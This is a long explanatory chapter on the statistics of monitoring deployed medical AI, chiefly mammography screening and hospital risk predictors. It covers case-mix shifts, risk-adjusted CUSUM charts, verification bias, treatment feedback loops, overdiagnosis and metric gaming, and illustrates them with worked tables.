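A service's case mix is the makeup of its patients, including their age and risk and how common and severe the disease is among them. A service that compares this year's figures with last year's assumes that its case mix has stayed about the same. If it has changed, the comparison can hide a fault in the AI or suggest one that doesn't exist.

The table shows four invented years in the programme of 100,000 screens. In all four, specificity is 98.5% and every cancer the AI misses is found before the next screen.

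| | Ordinary year | Fewer cancers, same AI | More cancers, worse AI | More cancers, same AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women with breast cancer | 600 | 300 | 800 | 800 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% | 60% | 80% |
| Cancers found at screening | 480 | 240 | 480 | 640 |
| False alarms | 1,491 | 1,496 | 1,488 | 1,488 |
| Positive predictive value | 24% | 14% | 24% | 30% |
| Interval cancers | 120 | 60 | 320 | 160 |

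When cancers fall from 6 to 3 per 1,000 women, the positive predictive value falls from 24% to 14%, although the AI reads as well as before. The number of false alarms hardly changes, because they come from the 99% of women who have no cancer. A similar fall could happen when a new programme invites women back for a second screen, because the first one has already found the tumours that had built up over the years.

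The year with more cancers and a worse AI is more dangerous because none of the early indicators change. The AI misses 40% of cancers instead of 20%, but there are more cancers to find, so it still detects 4.8 per 1,000 women. The recall rate and the positive predictive value also stay the same. The only sign of the fault is the rise in interval cancers from 120 to 320.

A rise in cancers on this scale is plausible. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) reports that many routine cancer screening programmes stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and detected sharply more cancers when they resumed. An AI that got worse after screening resumed could have kept a normal detection rate because there were more cancers to find.

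Even the number of interval cancers can rise when the AI hasn't changed. In a year with 800 cancers, an unchanged AI would have 160 interval cancers, a third more than usual. Sensitivity correctly differs between the last two columns, at 60% and 80%, but it can also fall when the patients change and the AI doesn't.

### Three kinds of shift

Let x be the AI's input, here the mammogram, and let y be whether the woman has cancer. Dolin and colleagues distinguish three ways the data can change after a hospital starts using an AI.

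In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes but the relation between image and disease, p(y|x), stays the same. Suppose an AI finds 85% of cancers in most women but 65% in women with dense breasts, where normal tissue looks white on a mammogram, as tumours do. If a quarter of the cancers are in dense breasts, its overall sensitivity is 80%. If that share rises to half, its sensitivity falls to 75%, even though it reads each kind of breast as well as before.

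In label shift, the disease becomes more or less common, but women with cancer have the same range of images as before, and so do women without it, so p(y) changes and p(x|y) stays the same. This is the kind of shift affecting the unchanged AI in the table. Its sensitivity and specificity stay the same, while its positive predictive value, detection rate and interval cancers change. The chance of cancer at a given score also changes. A score that corresponded to a 10% chance when 6 women in 1,000 had the disease corresponds to about 5% when 3 in 1,000 do.

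In concept drift, the probability that a given image shows cancer, p(y|x), changes while the mix of images, p(x), stays the same. For example, pathologists might reclassify as harmless some abnormalities that they counted as cancer last year. The AI would still recall the same women, but more of its recalls would be false alarms.

| Shift | Recall rate | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
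| Covariate shift (the images) | Often moves | Can move | Can move |
| Label shift (how common cancer is) | Hardly moves | Moves | Steady |
| Concept drift (which images mean cancer) | Steady | Moves | Can move |

In practice the shifts occur together, so a service can't simply read the cause from a table like this. Rotalinti and colleagues, who report the views of an expert group convened by the British medicines regulator, warn that a fall in accuracy does not by itself identify concept drift, because the other two shifts can also lower accuracy. The terminology isn't settled. Their review also classes a change in the AI's own threshold as concept drift, although moving a threshold doesn't change the disease.

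### Adjusting for risk

Risk adjustment tries to remove the effect of differences between patients from the outcome figures. Before monitoring starts, statisticians use past records to build a model that estimates each patient's chance of a bad outcome under normal care. They then compare actual outcomes with the model's predictions for the same patients.

The risk-adjusted CUSUM builds this into the running total described earlier. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, give the version for deaths after surgery:

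Xₜ = max(0, Xₜ₋₁ + mₜ)

mₜ = log(R / (1 − pₜ + R·pₜ)) if patient t dies

mₜ = log(1 / (1 − pₜ + R·pₜ)) if patient t survives

Here pₜ is the patient's predicted chance of dying, and R is the rise in the odds of death that the chart should detect, often a doubling.

Wittenberg (2022), in *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts*, fitted a risk model to 2,218 heart operations at a British hospital. In the model, a patient with the lowest risk score had about a 2.5% chance of dying within 30 days, and one with a score of 29, higher than 95% of patients, had about a 19% chance. With R set at 2, the total rises by 0.67 if the low-risk patient dies and by 0.52 if the high-risk patient dies. It falls by 0.02 if the low-risk patient survives and by 0.17 if the high-risk patient does. A surgeon who takes on difficult cases therefore gets more credit for each survival and less blame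 for each death.

Steiner and Woodall calculate that when 5% of patients are expected to die, an alarm limit of 2.9 gives a false alarm about once every 1,300 patients. A surgeon who does 200 operations a year would get one every six or seven years.

In breast screening, the bad outcome is an interval cancer, which is rare enough to simplify the formula. To detect a rise of 25%, the total gains about 0.22 for each interval cancer that occurs and loses 0.25 for each one the model predicted. Suppose the programme has 220 interval cancers in a year. If the model predicted the usual 176, the total tends to rise by about 5. If the model predicted 220 because more of the women were older or had dense breasts, the total tends to fall by about 6, which clears the AI of causing the increase.

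### Bristol and Shipman

Statisticians tried these methods on real data from two British scandals. At the Bristol Royal Infirmary, an unusually large share of babies died after heart surgery. According to the Nuffield Trust (2017), a national register had collected results from every heart surgery unit since 1977 but did not adjust them for risk, so people could blame a bad result on case mix. The register also kept the units anonymous to encourage honest reporting, but the Trust says this helped to conceal careless reporting. The second scandal was that of Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered more than 200 of his patients, mostly older women, before his arrest in 1998.

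Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003), in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, reanalysed both sets of records using a test related to the CUSUM. The test adds up similar scores but does not reset the total to zero, and it has two limits. The statisticians conclude that results are worse than they should be if the total goes above the upper limit, and that they are not if it falls below the lower one. They keep collecting data while the total is between the two.

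The upper limit depends on the error rates the statisticians will accept. *The Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (Lauritzen, 2004), a set of Oxford lecture notes, gives it as approximately log((1 − β)/α), where α is the chance of a false alarm and β is the chance of missing a real problem. If both are 1%, the limit is 4.6, and if both are one in a million, it is 13.8. A chart designed to detect a doubling of deaths adds 0.69 for each death and subtracts 1 for each death expected. A doctor whose patients died at twice the expected rate would pass the lower limit after about 24 deaths and the higher one after about 72.

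Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues found that the alarm for Bristol could have sounded after publication of the 1991 register. The surgery they examined there continued until 1995. They also tested a team of heart surgeons in London who operated on adults, and found no significant departure from the expected results.

Statistical monitoring would have raised an alarm about Shipman in 1985 or in 1997, depending on the data source and the doctors he was compared with. The 1985 date comes from the death certificates he signed for patients aged 65 or over who died at home or in his practice. By then, the total for women had passed even the one-in-a-million limit on the chart. But Spiegelhalter and Best (2004) say in *Shipman's statistical legacy* that he could have been detected then only in theory, because data on the death rates of individual doctors had never been available.

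The twelve-year gap between the two dates matters for AI too. Both analyses covered the same deaths, but their answers differed because the records and the comparison had changed.

A system that monitors every doctor can also raise many false alarms even when the chance of one is low for each doctor. England and Wales had more than 27,000 family doctors. If each had a 1% chance of a false alarm, about 270 would be wrongly flagged. At one in a million, probably none would. Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues (2012), in *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation*, describe the same problem at the English hospital regulator, which monitored more than 200,000 indicators for excess deaths at once.

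These calculations assume that the risk model is right. A team at Imperial College London tested a monitoring system on 1,009 family doctors between 1993 and 1999, using CUSUM charts that allowed for multiple testing and for unmeasured differences between patients. Twelve doctors set off the alarm, including Shipman. Spiegelhalter and Best report that the other eleven had many patients who died in care homes, which probably explained the alarms. At that rate, monitoring all 27,000 doctors would have produced nearly 300 such alarms. According to a statement to the Thirlwall Inquiry, the public inquiry into the deaths of babies at an English hospital, the system would have flagged Shipman an estimated 18 months before anyone raised concerns.

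Spiegelhalter and Best conclude that such charts are feasible with good data, but only as a screening tool for deciding where to investigate. For a mammography AI, a radiologist would then review the interval cancers, or an engineer would check the scanners.

### Can adjustment make the comparison worse?

The eleven doctors illustrate the most common objection. Lilford, Brown and Nicholl (2007), in *Use of process measures to monitor the quality of clinical practice*, call it a fallacy to think that risk adjustment removes the effect of differences between patients, because a model cannot adjust for risks that nobody has measured. For example, a breast screening service may know every woman's age but not which of them take hormones.

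Adjustment can also add bias if the same recorded fact means different things in different places. Ignoring this difference is known as the constant risk fallacy.

Risk adjustment can hide a worse AI if centres record risk factors differently. If two centres each screen 100,000 women with the same true risk, a sound AI might leave 176 interval cancers at each. The risk model puts a woman's chance of an interval cancer at 1.6 in 1,000, or 3.2 in 1,000 if staff have recorded a family history of breast cancer. One centre counts only mothers and sisters, so 10% of its women have a recorded family history and the model predicts 176 interval cancers. The other counts any relative, so 30% have one and the model predicts 208. An AI at the second centre could therefore leave 32 extra women with an interval cancer and still look average. Comparing the raw totals would have avoided this error.

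Mohammed, Deeks and colleagues (2009), in *Evidence of methodological bias in hospital standardised mortality ratios*, found signs of bias in the ratios of English hospitals. The ratio is a hospital's deaths divided by the number a model expects, multiplied by 100, and it ranged from 88 to 140 at the four hospitals they studied. They concluded that two of the model's variables, an index of the patient's other illnesses and whether the admission was an emergency, were "unsafe". *Predicting hospital mortality among frequently readmitted patients* explains that the bias could come from differences in how hospitals code illnesses and admit patients, rather than in the quality of care.

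Aylin, Bottle and Jarman (2009), in *Monitoring mortality*, responded on behalf of the unit that calculates the ratios. Their side has some support, because leaving other illnesses out of the model changed the ratio by more than 5 points at only 16% of English hospital trusts, and the gap between 88 and 140 is much larger. This doesn't settle whether the remaining gap is due to care.

Lilford and colleagues reject outcomes as a basis for rewarding or punishing hospitals, but they accept that an abrupt change, or a deviation of three standard deviations or more, is a good reason to investigate. In the programme of 100,000, three standard deviations above 176 is about 216, so the 220 for the AI that misses twice as many visible cancers would be just high enough to justify an investigation. A service that compares itself with its own past also avoids much of the constant risk fallacy, provided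 that its staff keep recording data in the same way.

A standardised mortality ratio compares observed deaths with expected deaths. It can rise because more patients die or because the expected number falls, which happens if staff record fewer of the patients' illnesses. *A Simple Insightful Approach to Investigating a Hospital Standardised Mortality Ratio* (Mohammed and Stevens, 2013) examines an English hospital trust whose ratio rose from 99 to 118 in a year. Mohammed and Stevens plotted observed and expected deaths separately, which any service can do.

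The choice of baseline can also mislead. Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues describe a hospital trust in Somerset that had 37 cases of a dangerous bloodstream infection in one year and 23 in the next. The government based the trust's targets on the second year. The trust then had 40, 41 and 38 cases and missed its targets, probably because it had been lucky in the baseline year. A screening service that judged its AI against one year with unusually few interval cancers would make the same mistake.

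Even with a correct risk model, the false-alarm rate of a risk-adjusted chart can change with the mix of patients. Wittenberg simulated more than 100,000 scenarios and found that a change in the mix could almost double the expected number of false alarms. Statisticians therefore have to recalculate the chart's alarm limit when the mix changes.

### Watching the images instead

Input-drift monitoring avoids the wait for outcomes. Software compares a recent batch of images with an older reference batch and raises an alarm if they differ too much. It can compare simple properties, such as brightness or the women's ages, or numerical summaries of the whole image.

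The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is a common measure of the difference between two batches of images. To compare brightness, the software calculates the share of each batch that is darker than each brightness level, then takes the largest gap between the two shares. A gap of about 6 percentage points is significant at the 5% level with 1,000 images in each batch, but 0.6 points is enough with 100,000. A large programme will therefore get alarms about differences too small to matter. A programme that tests 100 properties at a time should also expect about five false alarms by chance alone.

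An alarm that the images have changed is weak evidence that the AI has got worse. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore and colleagues (2024) tested three methods of detecting changes in medical images, including chest X-rays from when COVID-19 emerged. They found that an AI's accuracy was a poor guide to whether the images had changed, and that detection depended heavily on the number of images and the kind of patients.

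The two sometimes go together. Rotalinti and colleagues classify the mammography upgrade that tripled an AI's recall rate as covariate shift, and a monitor tracking pixel brightness would probably have caught it as well.

The opposite failure, in which the AI gets worse while the images look the same, is more serious. In the year with more cancers and a worse AI, only 200 of the 100,000 mammograms (0.2%) change from healthy to cancerous, and no test of the whole batch would detect that. A faulty update to the AI would not change the images at all, although it might change the AI's scores, which software can monitor in the same way. Concept drift by definition does not change the images.

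Dolin and colleagues add that tests for covariate shift assume the relation between image and disease has stayed constant, which a service usually cannot verify without knowing who had cancer. They propose using a shift in the data as the trigger for a separate test of the AI's accuracy. That test needs true diagnoses, so a service can use input monitoring to decide when to check its AI, but not as a replacement for the check.

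### Keeping a comparison group

The surest remedy is to keep a control group of the kind described earlier, a random share of women whose mammograms two radiologists read without the AI. *Using hospital mortality rates to judge hospital performance* explains, in its discussion of risk adjustment, that statistical control works only for factors that people can identify and measure accurately, whereas randomisation also balances factors nobody has thought of.

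Suppose the control group has 10,000 of the 100,000 women and its radiologists have a sensitivity of 80%. When cancers rise to 8 per 1,000 women, they rise in both groups. If the AI is unchanged, both groups have about 1.6 interval cancers per 1,000 women. If the AI's sensitivity has fallen to 60%, its group has about 3.2, and the difference is visible without a risk model.

A comparison group also makes the early indicators useful again. In the year with more cancers and a worse AI, the AI detects 4.8 cancers per 1,000 women, which looks normal. The radiologists detect 6.4 per 1,000 in their group, or 64 cancers where the AI's rate would have given 48. That gap is about two standard deviations, enough to raise questions within months of screening. In a national programme of 900,000 women with the same share in the comparison group, the gap would be about six standard deviations.

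Smaller faults take much longer. The table shows how many years of screening the programme of 100,000 would need to detect a 25% rise in interval cancers, with the same 5% test and 80% power as before:

| Share of women read without the AI | Radiologists' readings per year | Years of screening needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20,000 | 9 |
| 30% | 60,000 | 4 |
| 50% | 100,000 | 3 |

With a perfectly known baseline, the same programme would need only nine months. The extra years are needed to avoid assuming that the patients, the scanners and the record-keeping stayed the same. A national programme could hold back 10% and detect the rise after about a year of screening. That would take 180,000 readings, or about 3,350 hours at the slower of the two reading speeds in the German study. A country could provide even twice that many hours.

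Randomising is ethically difficult because some women get what the service believes is the worse reading. If the Swedish results applied, 10,000 women whose mammograms were read without AI support would have about 14 fewer cancers found at screening each year and perhaps two more interval cancers. But if the AI began to miss twice as many visible cancers, about 40 more of the other 90,000 women would get a false all-clear each year until someone noticed the fault. Randomising is easy to defend while nobody knows which reading is better, but it becomes harder to defend as evidence for the AI accumulates. The service would at least have to tell women that chance decides who reads their mammograms.

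A service could soften this by running the AI on the comparison group after the radiologists had made their decisions, and recalling any woman whom only the AI flagged. Every woman would then benefit from both. But the interval cancers in that group would no longer measure how well radiologists do alone, so the service would have to compare the cancers the radiologists found with those the AI found.

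Another option needs no radiologists and almost no staff time. When a manufacturer releases a new version of its AI, the service can keep the old version running for a random share of women and compare the two. This would expose a fault that came with the update, but not a fault that both versions share or a change in the scanners that harmed both equally.

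## When the AI's decisions shape the outcomes

A new scanner or an older population changes a screening programme's outcomes regardless of who reads the mammograms. An AI's decisions also change outcomes by determining which patients doctors examine further and, for some kinds of AI, treat. Statisticians therefore have to judge the AI using records that those decisions helped to create.

### Examining mainly the flagged patients

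Suppose an AI checks 10,000 patients for a disease. It flags 500, and doctors examine all of them. It clears the other 9,500, and doctors examine 190 of these, chosen at random:

| | Diseased | Healthy | Not examined | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 50 | 450 | 0 | 500 |
| Cleared | 1 | 189 | 9,310 | 9,500 |

A statistician who uses only the examined patients finds that the AI flagged 50 of the 51 who had the disease, so its sensitivity appears to be 98%. It cleared 189 of the 639 who did not, so its specificity appears to be 30%. Both figures are badly wrong because doctors examined every flagged patient but only one in fifty of the cleared ones, a problem called verification bias.

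Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. It relies on the fact that the AI's result is known for every patient, even though the disease is not. Doctors found the disease in 1 of the 190 cleared patients they examined, so about 50 of all 9,500 probably have it. The AI therefore flagged 50 of about 100 diseased patients:

sensitivity = P(flagged) × P(diseased | flagged) / [P(flagged) × P(diseased | flagged) + P(cleared) × P(diseased | cleared)]

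= (0.05 × 0.1) / (0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 1/190) = 0.005 / 0.010 = 50%

The corrected specificity is 9,450 of 9,900, or about 95%.

The correction assumes that, among patients with the same AI result, the decision to examine someone did not depend on whether they had the disease. Statisticians call this "missing at random". Choosing the 190 randomly guarantees it. If doctors had instead examined 190 cleared patients who complained of symptoms, the disease would have been more common among them than among the other cleared patients, and the estimate of 50 missed patients would be too high. Statisticians can adjust for symptoms by calculating separately for patients with and without them, but only if someone recorded the symptoms.

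The corrected figure is also very imprecise because it depends on a single patient. The 95% confidence interval for 1 in 190 runs from about 0.01% to 2.9%, so the number of missed patients could be anywhere from 1 to about 275, and the sensitivity from 15% to 98%. If doctors examined 3,800 cleared patients and found 20 with the disease, the range for sensitivity would narrow to about 39% to 62%.

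In breast screening, follow-up replaces the random examinations. The naive sensitivity of the programme of 100,000 is 100% until interval cancers appear and lower it to 74%. Some bias remains, because a missed tumour that causes no symptoms before the next screen still counts as a correct all-clear. A random check would help little unless it was large, because a sample of 190 cleared women would include nobody with an interval cancer about seven times in ten.

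### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Some AI systems predict events that doctors can prevent. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that warns when a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is likely to develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone. If the treatment works, the blood pressure never falls and the warning looks like a false alarm.

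Imagine 1,000 such patients, of whom 80 would develop low blood pressure without extra treatment. The AI flags 100 patients, including 60 of the 80. Its predictions are identical in all three columns:

| | No treatment after a warning | Treatment prevents half the events | Treatment prevents 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events among the 100 flagged | 60 | 30 | 6 |
| Events among the 900 cleared | 20 | 20 | 20 |
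| Total events | 80 | 50 | 26 |
| Observed positive predictive value | 60% | 30% | 6% |
| Observed sensitivity | 75% | 60% | 23% |

The hospital with the best patient outcomes appears to have the worst AI. Its patients would be worse off if it dropped the AI or retrained it on these records.

*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) shows the same effect in simulations of an AI whose accuracy never changed. When the share of patients who received treatment because of the AI's warnings rose by 16 percentage points, the observed sensitivity was off by about 40% of its true value and the positive predictive value by about 65%.

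A bad prediction can also cause the outcome it predicts. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a hypothetical AI that decides who may receive ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. The AI gives a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance, so the patient does not get ECMO and dies. When the developers retrain the AI on records that include such deaths, its estimate for the next similar patient falls to 0%.

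Suppose ECMO has since improved enough to save 30 in 100 of these patients. The hospital has no record of this, because it never offers them the treatment. If nine or fewer in 100 survive without ECMO, the AI's predictions would look accurate or a little optimistic, and a control chart of deaths would never raise an alarm. A doctor who had seen similar patients survive elsewhere might question the rule, and so might a statistician with records from a hospital that did not use it.

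An AI that reads mammograms mostly avoids both problems, because it detects a cancer that is already there and a biopsy confirms the cancer before treatment begins. Both problems would arise if a service used AI to estimate healthy women's five-year risk of cancer and offered preventive drugs to those at high risk.

### Finding a fault that treatment hides

In the table above, the number of events among the cleared patients stays at 20 however well the treatment works. Ansari and colleagues prove more generally that the negative predictive value, the share of cleared patients who stay well, doesn't depend on how well the treatment works, provided that the AI affects treatment only through its warnings.

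Hospitals can partly solve this problem by also counting events among cleared patients. Suppose the AI deteriorates until only 30 of its 100 flagged patients are truly at risk, and the treatment does nothing. The hospital would see 30 events among the flagged patients, the same number as with the good AI and a treatment that prevents half the events. But the cleared group would have 50 events instead of 20. The hospital can therefore detect the deterioration, as long as the total number of patients at risk has not changed and staff don't watch the cleared patients less closely because of the AI.

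Ansari and colleagues also propose a correction for the other measures. The true positive predictive value is the observed value plus the number of events prevented per patient flagged. In the middle column, that is 30% + 30/100 = 60%. But the hospital must know how many events the treatment prevented. If it assumed 30 when the real number was zero, it would correct the failing AI's 30% to 60% and see nothing wrong. Estimating the effect of treatment from ordinary records requires assuming that nothing unrecorded influenced both who got treated and how they fared, and the researchers acknowledge that nobody can test this assumption. Their paper is a preprint, and they have checked the correction only in simulations.

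A simpler idea is to judge the AI on patients who received no extra treatment, since its warnings did not change what happened to them. In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022), Feng, Gossmann and colleagues from the University of California, San Francisco, and the FDA worked out when this is sound. Untreated patients are mostly those the AI rated low-risk, so its overall error rate on them changes whenever doctors start treating more or fewer people. The team therefore monitors calibration, which means checking whether, for example, about 20% of the untreated patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the event.

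This works if doctors' treatment decisions depend only on the AI's prediction and other recorded facts, or if the effect of any unrecorded information they use stays constant. Suppose doctors can tell which of the patients rated 20% look sickest and treat them, so only 15% of the untreated patients have the event. If that five-point gap holds and the untreated rate later rises to 20%, the rate for everyone has also risen by five points. But if doctors notice the AI failing and rely more on their own judgement, the gap changes and can hide part of the rise. In the worst simulated case, where doctors changed their behaviour at the same moment as the AI failed, the chart's power fell by 30%.

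Doctors' trust in the AI can also delay detection. In the simulations, the alarm came much later when the fault affected the patients with the highest predicted risk and doctors treated nearly everyone the AI rated above 50%, because few untreated patients remained whose outcomes could reveal the fault. When the fault also affected low-risk patients, trust made little difference.

The team then tried the method on records from 2,434 patients, with an AI that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. They trained the AI on operations from January 2018 to May 2019, counted patients as treated if they received at least two anti-nausea drugs, and began monitoring in mid-December 2019. The chart raised an alarm in late 2020 and suggested that the change had begun in May. The hospital had altered how it gave anti-nausea drugs, the pandemic had changed which patients had surgery, and the virus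 had affected many patients' health. The chart could not show which of these was responsible, and the researchers say a dedicated team would need to investigate. No doctor had used this AI to decide on treatment, so the test shows that the chart can detect a change in real data, but not how well it works when an AI changes care.

### Seven charts for one AI

Some of the same researchers later compared several ways to monitor an AI that predicts whether a patient will need an unplanned return to hospital within 30 days. Doctors who see a high risk can book a follow-up appointment five days after discharge. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, simulated the patients and the doctors, and compared a naive chart with three alternatives:

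| Chart | It raises an alarm when |
|---|---|
| Naive | the observed predictive values fall too low, with no allowance for who got an appointment |
| Average | the predictive values fall too low after a correction for who got an appointment |
| Subgroup | the corrected values fall too low in any group named in advance |
| Overconfidence | the predicted risks are more extreme than the real rates in any group named in advance |

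The team tested each alternative chart on two kinds of data, giving six options besides the naive one. In the first, doctors were free to decide and closely followed the AI. In the second, appointments were assigned at random, with odds that favoured the AI's advice less strongly than the doctors did.

The correction in the average and subgroup charts gives more weight to patients who received an unlikely treatment. If a patient had a one in five chance of getting no appointment and got none, her result counts five times, once for herself and four times for similar patients who did get one.

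At the 500th patient, the researchers raised the risk of readmission by 10% or 20%. Depending on the run, this affected everyone, a known group of 40% of patients, or a group of 35% that did not match any group the charts tracked. The increase applied either to patients with an appointment or to those without one, giving twelve scenarios. Each chart was a form of CUSUM, with its limit set for a 10% chance of a false alarm over 4,000 patients.

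The naive chart was the fastest when the risk rose for everyone, but only because the appointments had lowered the observed positive predictive value before anything went wrong. In other scenarios it was among the slowest. The overconfidence chart was consistently the best of the corrected charts, usually by a wider margin when the fault was smaller or affected fewer patients.

Randomising appointments sped up detection only when the risk rose among patients who had an appointment. Doctors gave appointments to fewer than half of patients, so assigning appointments at random put more patients in that group. When the risk rose among patients without an appointment, randomising slowed detection because it moved patients out of that group. Randomising made little difference to the overconfidence chart.

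The researchers think it is reasonable to use the overconfidence chart without randomisation for this AI, which helps hospitals because they would find it hard to assign care at random. But the chart still assumes that doctors' decisions depend only on recorded facts, and the simulation was designed to make that true. The average and subgroup charts have a further problem that gets worse as the AI improves. If doctors follow an accurate AI almost perfectly, almost no high-risk patient goes without an appointment, so there are no results to show what would have happened to the others without one.

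The methods are still incomplete. Ansari and colleagues note that the charts in both papers can detect that an AI has changed but not by how much, and that the charts for predictive values do not cover an AI that encourages a treatment doctors already used. Dolin and colleagues, who want statistical monitoring to become standard, leave finding the causes of failures to future research. Withholding the AI's warnings from randomly chosen patients would avoid most of these assumptions, but raises the same ethical difficulty as a permanent comparison group in screening.

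### Harmless cancers that count as successes

In cancer screening, the AI's decisions can make it look better than it is. Some tumours grow so slowly that they would never cause symptoms in the patient's lifetime, and finding one is called overdiagnosis. The patient has surgery and perhaps radiotherapy that she did not need, yet the pathologist correctly reports a cancer and the programme records a success. No one can tell from a biopsy which cancers would have stayed harmless, so overdiagnosis can be detected only in totals across many patients.

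The table compares the radiologists in the programme of 100,000 with two imaginary AIs. AI A finds 80 extra cancers, all of them harmless. AI B finds 40 of the cancers that would otherwise have surfaced before the next screen:

| | Radiologists | AI A | AI B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 1,950 | 2,250 | 2,100 |
| Cancers found at screening | 500 | 580 | 540 |
| Positive predictive value | 26% | 26% | 26% |
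| Interval cancers | 176 | 176 | 136 |
| Sensitivity | 74% | 77% | 80% |

A looks like twice as large an improvement as B when measured by cancers found, but it harms 80 women a year and helps none. Even its sensitivity is higher than the radiologists'. The difference between A and B shows up only in the interval cancers.

An unchanged number of interval cancers doesn't prove overdiagnosis, however. An AI might find tumours that would have become dangerous only after five or ten years, which would be a benefit but would not reduce interval cancers in the next two. To tell these cases apart, statisticians have to follow the women through later screening rounds. If the AI only found cancers earlier, later rounds will find fewer, and the gap between the group's total and a comparison group's will gradually close. If the extra cancers would never have come to light, the gap will remain. Both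 groups' mammograms must be read the same way in these later rounds, or the AI will keep adding harmless cancers to one group's total. The MASAI trial's two years of follow-up are too short to show how many of its 65 extra cancers were overdiagnosed.

Another check is the number of advanced cancers per 1,000 women, which should fall if screening finds dangerous tumours early. The share of cancers that are advanced is a poor substitute, because finding harmless cancers lowers it. If 100 of the radiologists' 500 cancers are advanced, the share is 20%. Adding AI A's 80 harmless cancers lowers it to 17%, although just as many women have advanced disease. Harmless cancers also make survival figures misleading, since every woman with one survives it.

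### Improving the number without improving care

A hospital that pays for an AI, or a regulator that judges one, will often want a single figure. Each of the obvious candidates can improve while care stays the same or gets worse:

| Figure judged alone | How it can improve without better care | Figure that would expose this |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | Flag more slow-growing tumours | Interval and advanced cancers per 1,000 women |
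| Positive predictive value | Recall only the most obvious cases | Cancers found per 1,000 women |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | Recall far more women | False alarms per 1,000 women |
| Share of cancers that are small | Add small, harmless tumours | Large cancers per 1,000 women |
| Warned patients who stay well | Warn patients who were never at risk | Events among all patients |

The English standard is that 55% of invasive cancers should measure less than 15 millimetres. A service that finds 500 invasive cancers, 250 of them small, falls short at 50%. If its supplier lowered the AI's threshold and the AI found 80 more small, harmless cancers, the figure would rise to 330 of 580, or 57%. The service would then meet the standard without having found any dangerous cancer earlier.

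The last row concerns the AI that warns of low blood pressure. If treatment prevents half the events, 70 of the 100 flagged patients stay well, but 40 of those would have stayed well without treatment. The treatment helped only the other 30. A supplier paid for each flagged patient who stays well could raise that number from 70 to 170 by having the AI flag 100 more healthy patients, who would all be treated unnecessarily.

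A developer who tries several thresholds and keeps the one that scores best on the hospital's chosen measure will get the same result without intending to.

Two measures are harder to improve together than one alone, because moving a threshold usually improves one and worsens the other, whereas a real gain in accuracy can improve both. But some pairs can also improve for other reasons. In the German study PRAIM, the group whose scans were read with AI had both a higher detection rate and a higher positive predictive value. A better reader would be expected to produce this result, but so would an AI that had become good at recognising slow-growing tumours. Distinguishing these explanations requires data on interval cancers, or on advanced cancers in later screening rounds.

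### Who decides what happened to the patient

Outcome monitoring also assumes that the recorded outcome does not depend on the AI. In breast screening this is mostly true, because a pathologist examines the tissue, and an AI that looks at X-rays has no obvious reason to make the same mistakes as a person, or another AI, that looks at cells. Pathologists can also usually identify an invasive tumour with little doubt.

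Pathologists have more room for judgement when they diagnose borderline changes in the milk ducts, so the AI's score can influence them. Suppose a programme would otherwise record 500 detected cancers a year, and its pathologists see 100 doubtful samples. If knowing that the AI gave the mammogram its highest score leads them to call ten more of those samples cancer, the programme records 510. The effect is modest, and a laboratory can prevent it by not giving pathologists the AI's score.

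Hospital diagnoses such as sepsis depend much more on what doctors do. A doctor who sees a warning orders blood tests and records the results, whereas a similar patient without a warning may recover before anyone tests for sepsis. If an AI flags 50 of 100 patients with mild sepsis, and doctors diagnose all of those but only 20 of the others, the records contain 70 cases and the AI's sensitivity appears to be 71% instead of 50%. This is verification bias again, but here nobody notices that 30 patients went undiagnosed. The hospital admissions in the study of the readmission AI could have a similar flaw, since Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues note that emergency staff may be more likely to readmit patients whom the AI had rated high-risk.

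Doctors can also influence the AI's predictions. In *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) discuss an early sepsis warning system from Epic, an American maker of hospital record software. They give its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random patient with sepsis above one without it, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The system scored 0.62 on predictions made up to the time patients met the criteria for sepsis, but 0.47 when predictions made after doctors had begun to plan treatment were excluded. Part of its apparent skill probably came from the doctors' own suspicions, which were reflected in the tests they ordered.

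In a similar check, a later version of the system's score fell only from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90, depending on the hospital or setting, so this is not true of every such AI. Yang and colleagues also caution that leaving out predictions changes which patients are being compared, so the drop does not measure exactly how much the doctors contributed. But other research they cite, covering about 42.9 million hospital stays, found that models using only administrative data and records of staff activity, with no laboratory results, vital signs or clinical notes, came close to the published results of models that used full records.

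*A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a related fault in a hospital risk model called BEACON, which treated recently ordered laboratory tests as one sign that staff were concerned about a patient. As the tests grew old, the predicted risk fell, and a doctor could mistake this for recovery. An earlier test on stored data had found only a minor effect. If the lower score led staff to order fewer tests, the score would fall further.

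In such cases, the AI's predictions may match outcomes only because skilled doctors are still at work. They notice that a patient looks ill, order the tests that the AI reads and make the diagnosis later used to check its prediction. If a hospital reduced their number because the AI's record was good, both the AI's inputs and the standard for judging it would get worse. Yang and colleagues propose expert case review for a sample of patients. The reviewers would not see the AI's output or the later outcome, and would use only the information available at the time, such as the records up to six in the morning on the third day after pancreatic surgery.

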